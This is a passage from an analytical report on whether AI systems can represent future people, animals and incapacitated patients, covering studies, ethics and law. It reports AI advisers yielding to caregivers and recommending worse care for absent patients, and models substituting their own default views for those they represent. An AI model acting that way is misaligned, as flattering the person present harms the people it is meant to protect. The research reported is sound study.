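The trustee votes for whichever option has the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a carbon tax scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 over six periods, while having no tax scores 60 in each. If α is 1, the tax wins by 390 to 360. If α is 0.5, it loses by about 97 to 118. The designer's choice of α can therefore reverse the vote even when the forecasts stay the same. The researchers also tried a simpler version in which the model gave one short-term and one long-term score.

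They separately asked each model for its own position, without any biography. On the contested proposals, these default positions tended to be liberal. The table shows how often votes on those proposals matched the default:

| | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
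| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

When the models switched from delegate to trustee, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. In effect, the models often treated the positions they already leaned towards as good for Republicans.

Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on the five issues where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This shift cannot show that the models reasoned well about the long term, because their default positions matched the experts' on all five issues. A trustee that simply drifted towards its default would have produced the same result.

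The voters were invented and the models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the method that revealed the bias. Fulay and colleagues could detect the trustee's bias because they had a delegate's vote to compare it with. No such vote exists for someone born in 2100, so a model could replace her interests with its own default position without anyone noticing.

### How language models treat animals' interests

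To test AI models' default views about animals, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that express speciesism, or discrimination based on species, such as a remark about enjoying new pigskin leather. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat, which roughly matches Western attitudes to these practices. People disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, so the low figure is not necessarily a mistake. But an AI that speaks for animals should not assume that an animal's suffering depends on whether people will wear it or eat it.

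When models act for customers, their actions can also follow public opinion. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, asked ten models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Random booking would have avoided exploiting animals 65% of the time on average. The best model did so 64.7% of the time and the others 19% to 40%. The researchers had made a harmful option the closest match to each request, so a human travel agent might have done badly too. When the prompt described the company as one that cares about people, animals and places, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

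Results also varied greatly between outings. The models avoided harmful options 83% of the time when a customer wanted to swim with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when the request favoured a marine park in Orlando. They generally did better on activities whose public coverage focused more on animal welfare, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. The researchers suspect this reflects the training text, though they could not inspect it. If so, an AI spokesman would be least useful to animals whose treatment people seldom question, even though those animals need one most.

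Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little extra fuel. In the prompt, the researchers wrote that the crew would be scored partly on its morality, without defining morality or mentioning animals. Under this prompt, the models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. Without the reference to morality, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over more than 84%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 0.4% to 100%.

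Even adding four points about how the tractor worked raised the rate from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are worth money. Jotautaitė and colleagues had found the reverse when they asked models to write text. The models often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming others. No real animal was at risk in either study, and a model may behave differently when one is. But if instructions about a tractor change how a model treats a boar, the model does not weigh the boar's interests consistently.

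Models can also change for the better. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* describes asking GPT-4 in October 2023 about a farmer who had poisoned his neighbour's animals. The model usually ignored the animals' welfare unless they were cats or dogs. When ChatGPT was asked about a poisoned fish farm in November 2025, it listed the suffering and death of the fish. A council that relied on a chatbot to speak for fish would have received a different opinion after a software update, even though the fish had not changed.

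### How to check a spokesman without an answer key

Suppose a council wants to consult an AI that speaks for koalas when it decides whether to build a road through a forest. It can start by checking whether the AI's advice is stable. The developer should ask the same question in many wordings, using several models, and add irrelevant instructions like those about the tractor. If the AI opposes the road under one prompt and accepts it under another, its answers reflect the prompts rather than the koalas' interests. Stable advice could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share a bias, as all nine did against wild animals in the tractor game.

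The council can also compare the claims the AI makes for the koala with evidence from welfare science, including preference tests, stress hormone levels and records of where koalas go. Because a model may repeat published results, a harder test would be to have it predict the outcome of an experiment that scientists have not yet run. Developers could then score its accuracy, but only on questions that an animal can answer by its behaviour.

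Researchers cannot survey people born in 2100, but they could test a model's ability to speak for future people by using the past. They could train a model only on text written before 1950, have it answer as a citizen of 2020, and compare its answers with surveys from that year. It would probably get some things badly wrong, and those mistakes would help show which claims about future people deserve the least trust. Correct answers would be weaker evidence that such claims can be trusted, because values might change in other ways over the next 75 years.

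Whoever builds the character should publish its prompt, its sources, who paid for it and which interests it puts first. If it weighs present against future benefits, they should publish that weighting too, since changing α alone reversed the vote on the carbon tax. A resident could then challenge the assumption that koalas are better off staying in this forest than moving to another one, which is more useful than arguing with the character.

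The council could also commission rival spokesmen, one to argue for leaving the koalas where they are, another for moving them, and a third for a different species. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people debate policy with several simulated characters, including devil's advocates, and can challenge or revise any of the arguments. *KITA AI* (2026) gives its characters different ethical frameworks and reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right. If the council's spokesmen failed to agree, councillors could trace the disagreement to a particular assumption and decide for themselves whether to accept it.

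Rival AI systems built on the same model may all drift towards its default position, so the council should use different models and let people who know the forest write some of the prompts. It should also circulate the arguments in writing before the meeting, because participants in Tran and colleagues' study hesitated to speak over one talking koala, and three AI speakers would give the ecologist even less chance to speak.

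## Should an AI system ever hold the power to consent for someone

A council that listens to an AI koala can still ignore it, but some bioethicists would let an AI system make the decision. Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that if a patient has not appointed anyone to decide for her, accurate software rather than her relatives should choose her treatment.

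The argument for an AI proxy runs roughly like this:

1. The power to decide for someone should go to whoever can best work out what she would want or, failing that, what is good for her.
2. An AI system can do this better than the people available.
3. The AI system should therefore have the power.

Letting an AI system consent for someone is most attractive when the people available know little about the represented party or have a stake in the result. A patient without relatives may wait weeks for a guardian who has never met her, while software could search her records the same afternoon. A son may stand to inherit a house whose value is being spent on his mother's care. Owners pay their animals' vet bills, and today's voters get cheap electricity from a policy that leaves radioactive waste to later generations. An AI system doesn't stand to inherit anything or get tired. AI Frontiers'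 *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, suggests that AI proxies could represent children, animals and future generations when legislatures make policy.

No predictor that uses a patient's own writing has yet been clearly more accurate than the average answer, so the claim about accuracy is premature. It may turn out to be true, but even then the argument could fail for other reasons.

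### Whether the right answer is enough

Suppose software predicts that a man would refuse dialysis, because most men of his age and income would. The prediction may be correct, but the reasoning might insult him. Some critics therefore think a surrogate must decide for reasons the patient would accept as his own. Annoni (2024) argues more generally in *It is not about autonomy* that giving a patient the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy.

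The predictor's defenders accuse their critics of a double standard. If the man's daughter remembered him saying last month that he would not want dialysis, but had no idea why, nobody would call it disrespectful to act on what she remembered. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* argues that it is unfair to demand more of software, especially as many patients cannot explain their own preferences.

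This is a good reply to the view that a surrogate must understand the patient's reasons. It does not show that any correct guess is enough, because the daughter is passing on something her father said. Reasons also help when circumstances change. If he refused dialysis because he hated travelling to hospital three times a week, a daughter who knew that would reconsider when a nurse offered to set it up at home. A program that had only a record of his refusal would probably predict that he would refuse home dialysis too.

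Annoni's objection applies to relatives too. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points out that if autonomy means the patient decides for herself, neither a human surrogate nor software can provide it. Annoni thinks other benefits could justify predictors, such as honouring a patient's identity and easing the burden on her surrogate. Those are reasons to let the surrogate use a predictor, but they do not require giving the predictor the surrogate's power to consent.

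The defenders have also made a concession that complicates the case for accuracy. Earp and colleagues think a predictor should forecast the choice that best fits a patient's values, even if she would have chosen differently. If a woman would have refused a drip only because needles terrified her, they think she should still get the medicine. This is sensible, but the software then has to distinguish the wishes that express her values from those that are only fears. The usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so recommending the drip would count as an error.

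### What a prediction leaves undecided

Even a perfectly calibrated prediction does not determine what doctors should do. Given the 78% chance that Joan would refuse antibiotics, doctors who withhold them run a 22% risk of letting her die against her wishes, while doctors who treat her run a 78% risk of giving her treatment she would have refused.

Suppose withholding treatment wrongly is *k* times as bad as giving it wrongly, and *p* is the chance that Joan would refuse. Doctors should then withhold treatment only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 75% if *k* is 3, so Joan gets no antibiotics, but 80% if *k* is 4, so she gets them.

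*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) argues that developers should penalise a wrong do-not-resuscitate recommendation more heavily than the opposite mistake, for much the same reason the majority gave in *Cruzan*. That seems right, but somebody has to choose how much more heavily, and the choice may determine whether Joan lives. Developers might try to use software to predict which mistake she would have thought worse, but few people leave any evidence about that. In practice, an engineer would probably set the same penalty for thousands of patients at once.

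Good average performance can also hide poor performance for some groups. Ahmad cites research showing that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States have do-not-resuscitate orders less often than white patients, partly because of mistrust and partly because preferences differ. Making the software recommend such orders equally often for every group might remove a bias or override what some patients want, and the figures alone do not show which it would do.

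### Where a surrogate's authority comes from

Suppose Joan's friend Maureen has played cards with her every Thursday for 40 years and can guess better than Peter how Joan would want her money spent. Peter should ask for Maureen's opinion, but she is still not entitled to use Joan's bank account, because Joan gave the power of attorney to Peter.

A supporter of AI proxies could answer that the law relies on signatures and family ties only because courts have no practical way to measure who knows a person best. But Joan may have chosen Peter while aware that Maureen knew her better, and her choice takes priority over accuracy. Hubbard and Greenblum can accept that priority, since their proposal covers only patients who have appointed nobody.

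Many people would say that a family's relationship with a patient who cannot consent gives it the authority to decide. Patients may be less attached to this view. The 2024 proposal for a personalised predictor cites a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after hearing that surrogates often do not know patients' preferences. That is still about one patient in five, and their wish should count. But relationship cannot explain the authority of a judge or a professional guardian, who may be a stranger to the patient.

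Strangers can hold the power to consent for someone because they are answerable to a court for how they use it. An AI system could be answerable in some ways, since its operator can keep a record of every output and a judge could have it switched off more easily than remove a relative who refuses to step down. However, the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer, and nobody can fine or imprison it, so a person or company has to bear the consequences. That person or company would reasonably insist on being able to overrule the AI, and would then be the real surrogate, with the AI as a tool.

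Philosophers have a similar dispute about government. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. If democracy is valuable only because it produces good results, people would be obliged to hand power to an algocrat that reliably produced better ones. Equality does not obviously rule this out, because a machine would not live among citizens as their social superior. The remaining objection is that citizens have an interest in seeing their society as something they made themselves.

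That objection hardly applies to Joan, a toddler or a pig, because others already decide for them. The case against an AI proxy for them depends much more on whether anyone is answerable for the proxy and whose interests it serves.

### Whose interests the system serves

A guardian must be loyal to the represented party, but an AI system follows the people who build, buy and instruct it, each of whom may want something different. A hospital that buys a predictor has a reason to prefer shorter stays, and a care home has a reason to keep its beds full. AI Frontiers warns that a proxy could be biased towards the views of the company that built it. A court can often spot a human guardian's conflict of interest, such as a nephew who stands to inherit, but bias in training data is much harder to find.

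The developers' own rules are mainly written for users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models defines "principals" as those whose instructions a model should act on: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. Under the constitution, a model should also care about everyone else's wellbeing, but it should not represent the other side's interests in a negotiation. It should also weigh the safety of vulnerable groups and the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI's instructions outranked those of developers, which outranked those of users. Text that a model came across in a document or email had no authority by default.

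Suppose Peter's agent finds an email in which Joan asks him not to cancel her magazine. Under either set of rules, the agent should treat her request as information, not as an instruction. That makes sense for Peter's assistant, because otherwise any stranger could control it by sending an email. But a proxy for Joan would have to put her interests first even though she gives it no instructions, and neither document creates such a general role.

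### When a caregiver asks for worse care

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI advisers protect a patient who is not in the conversation. The researchers used clinical guidelines and reference works to create 450 cases, split equally among older adults, children and animals. One AI model played a doctor or vet. Another played the patient's adult child, parent or owner, and replied to the advice for up to five rounds.

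In some conversations, the caregiver expressed no preference. In others, the caregiver kept asking for a particular option that was worse for the patient, while the medical facts stayed the same. The table covers cases in which the adviser had first answered a neutral question appropriately, and shows how often it recommended inappropriate care by the fifth round:

| Adviser | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Later went wrong, no preference expressed | Later went wrong, caregiver wanted the worse option |
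|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of these models could identify the right answer but then abandoned it. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 had gone wrong in 7% of cases by its first reply and in 42% after one follow-up. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while still explaining its objections. Asking for the worse option had much more effect than the caregiver's manner alone, such as sounding frightened or claiming to know the patient best.

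The researchers also took 112 of the cases about older adults and had either the patient or her adult child ask for the same inferior option. The advisers went wrong more often than in neutral conversations, by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did. The gap between those two increases could be due to chance. A patient with capacity may accept worse care for herself, but her child has no right to accept it for her, so the child's request should carry less weight. The advisers asked about the patient's preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies in which they first went wrong, and in 17.5% of their final replies when they gave appropriate advice to the end.

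The table probably exaggerates the problem. Another AI model judged the advice, and in a sample where it found an increase of 46.7 percentage points, two medical trainees found increases of 20.0 and 16.7. Real caregivers may also give up sooner than simulated ones. But both trainees saw the same pattern, and telling the advisers to put the patient first only partly fixed the problem. In children's cases, it reduced failures from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

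These models were advising a caregiver, and a developer could train a proxy differently. Even so, a proxy for Joan would hear from Peter, her doctors and her care home's manager, and very little from Joan. If it tended to agree with whoever was talking to it, it would be worst at protecting the people who most need a surrogate.

### When people help to build their own agents

One way to make an agent loyal might be to let the person it will represent help create it. Fell (2026) tried this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* with 12 people in the UK, on home energy, a less serious topic than medical care. GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own, and refined it where the two differed. Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered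 questions about new situations.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but when participants and agents answered separately, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents' answers were much more uniform, and they never chose a neutral option, although participants sometimes did. When asked whether electric cars should charge more slowly while renewable power was scarce, every agent that took the opposite side from its owner was in favour. Participants who objected worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents talked about managing the grid.

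Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had corrected the agent themselves and mostly saw it succeed, so they had good reason to feel confident, but nobody showed them where it failed. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. None of them could see that everybody else's agent tended toward the same answers.

Twelve people are too few to show how common this is. Few of them had settled views about energy tariffs, so some of the mismatch may come from people changing their answers. But opinions about life on a ventilator are often just as unsettled. Participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops trained their agents for advance care planning in much the same way, and this process could partly explain their high rate of agreement with the agents.

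### What the law allows

In the places this report has discussed most, the law does not let an AI system be a patient's surrogate. Section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act requires an attorney for health and welfare to be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation, a type of company that manages property for others, can be an attorney only for property and money. Section 19 has similar rules for deputies, who must also consent to their appointment. In Michigan, a patient advocate must be an adult individual and sign an acceptance before acting.

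Michigan's guardianship law is less restrictive. A court may appoint "a competent person", and the state's code counts organisations as persons, so a company could become a guardian and have an AI system make most of its recommendations. A professional guardian must send someone to visit the adult at least every three months, but this would offer little protection if the visitor couldn't change the recommendations. The court may not appoint an agency that profits from directly providing the adult with housing or medical care. Legislators could extend that rule to companies that supply software to the adult's hospital or care home.

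At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute denies it to AI, non-human animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, and North Dakota excluded much the same list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for a longer list that includes AI, animals, plants, land and bodies of water. In any of these states, an AI system's lawsuit on behalf of a river would fail because neither the system nor the river could be a party.

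These laws do not stop a hospital from consulting a predictor, and repealing them would not be enough to create an AI proxy. A 15-year-old and a company are both legal persons, but neither can be a health and welfare attorney in England. Personhood may not be necessary either. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults who die without recording a decision as having agreed to donate their organs. Parliament gave that rule legal effect without appointing anyone to apply it, and could do the same for a predictor's output. Software would then have the power to consent in practice, with no change to its legal status. However, the organ donation rule excludes adults who had lacked the capacity to understand it for a significant time before they died.

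### Four jobs an AI system could do

An AI system could supply evidence, give advice, halt a decision until a person reviews it, or make the decision. These jobs need different amounts of authority, and an AI system may be suited to one of them for an animal but not for a child.

| | Adult who has lost capacity | Child | Animal | Person not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply evidence | Yes, above all by finding her own statements | Yes, with a forecast for each option | Yes, about fear, pain and preferences | Yes, about future conditions |
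| Advise | Yes, if the surrogate can reject the advice | Yes, to parents and to the child | Yes, to owners, vets and inspectors | Yes, alongside rival advisers |
| Halt a decision | Yes, for a short time and if waiting is safe | Yes, when there are signs of danger or distress | Yes, and this is its most useful job | Only to require an official answer |
| Decide | Perhaps, if she chose it while she had capacity | No | No | No |

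An AI system that only supplies evidence needs the least authority, because someone else still has to judge what the evidence means. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that software might forecast whether a child will keep resisting a treatment. That could matter a great deal if continuing the treatment would mean nurses holding the child down every week.

An AI system's advice can become the decision without anyone intending it. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in intensive care whose children doubt that dialysis would help her, while an algorithm predicts that she would want it. American courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so doctors might feel bound by the prediction even if the hospital calls it advice. Earp and colleagues reply that families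 could decline to use the tool, and that hospital policy should keep people responsible for decisions. But a doctor who has read the prediction cannot easily ignore it. Hospitals should ask surrogates and doctors to write down their views before they see a prediction.

Advice from an AI may also give some surrogates confidence. Earp and colleagues mention adult children who always deferred to a domineering parent and now have to decide for that parent. Parents of sick children may want less help from AI. In *Between Hope and Skepticism*, a 2026 study of children with chronic illnesses, parents were open to using AI for reminders and alerts but hesitant to trust it with serious decisions.

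Halting a decision is usually easier to justify than making one, for the same reason that dissent needs less understanding than consent. If Joan has torn off her wristband three nights in a row, software could suspend the monitoring until a carer has found out whether she minds it. It could also delay a non-urgent operation that seems to conflict with something she wrote. Earp and colleagues think that disagreeing with the predictor could lead a relative to notice that money or grief was influencing him. A pig cannot ask anyone to stop, so a system that stops a procedure when it detects distress gives the pig something close to a veto.

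A halt can also do harm. A patient with sepsis may die while a committee discusses an alert, so the power to halt should not apply in emergencies, and each halt should expire unless a person renews it. Ahmad wants a similar safeguard against an AI system's recommendations, which families and doctors could appeal to people such as an ethics committee. An AI system acting for people not yet born should only be able to demand an explanation, because even short halts could let an unelected system obstruct a government repeatedly.

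### A capable adult who names an AI

Suppose Ruth is 71, has no children and has outlived most of her friends. She spends several months discussing medical treatment with an AI system, then signs a directive that names it as her decision-maker. She has capacity, and she does not want a stranger at the hospital to guess what she would like.

Ruth's case is the hardest because several objections to AI proxies don't apply. She gave the system its authority herself. She could have named a nephew she had met twice, and nobody would have tested how well he could predict her choices. Supporters of the personalised predictor already recommend asking people in advance how much weight its predictions should have compared with their human surrogates' judgment. It would be odd to ask Ruth this and then reject her answer because she wanted to give the predictor all the weight.

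But her confidence may have come from the kind of process Fell describes. Before she signs, someone should test the system on cases she has not discussed with it, then show her where it was wrong and how often the average answer would have done as well.

If Ruth loses capacity at 85, the company may by then have replaced the model several times or gone out of business. A nephew's authority would end with his death, and the system's authority likewise should not pass automatically to a new model she never tested. Keeping the old model would fix her views as they were at 71, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. A nephew might notice that Ruth, who had always dreaded care homes, now loves the singing on Fridays, but the software would have this information only if somebody entered it.

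In England today, the appointment would be invalid because the AI is not an individual. Ruth could not easily avoid this with an advance decision, because the Act requires her to specify the treatment she is refusing, and "whatever the AI says I would refuse" is probably not specific enough. Her doctors would still have to consider her written wishes, so they should consult the system and give its answer real weight.

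The law could go further and presume that the system's answer is correct. A named person could set it aside only on limited grounds, for instance because the software had changed, Ruth had never discussed anything like the present situation, or her current behaviour clearly contradicted the answer. Limiting the grounds would stop that person from substituting his own values for hers, which Ruth wanted to avoid. For now, the system should not be able to refuse life-sustaining treatment for her unless she recorded that refusal herself.

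Ruth might object that the risk is hers to take. But if her directive told doctors to toss a coin if she were ever unconscious, few people would think the doctors had to obey, because a coin toss doesn't express her views about treatment. A system that only repeats the average answer isn't much better than the coin as a guide to what Ruth in particular wants. A system that had repeatedly predicted her unusual choices in fair tests would be more like a very detailed directive that could answer questions. If a person or company were also legally answerable for running it, there would be little reason left to refuse her. Nobody could make the same choice on behalf of a toddler, a pig or someone who will be born in 2100.
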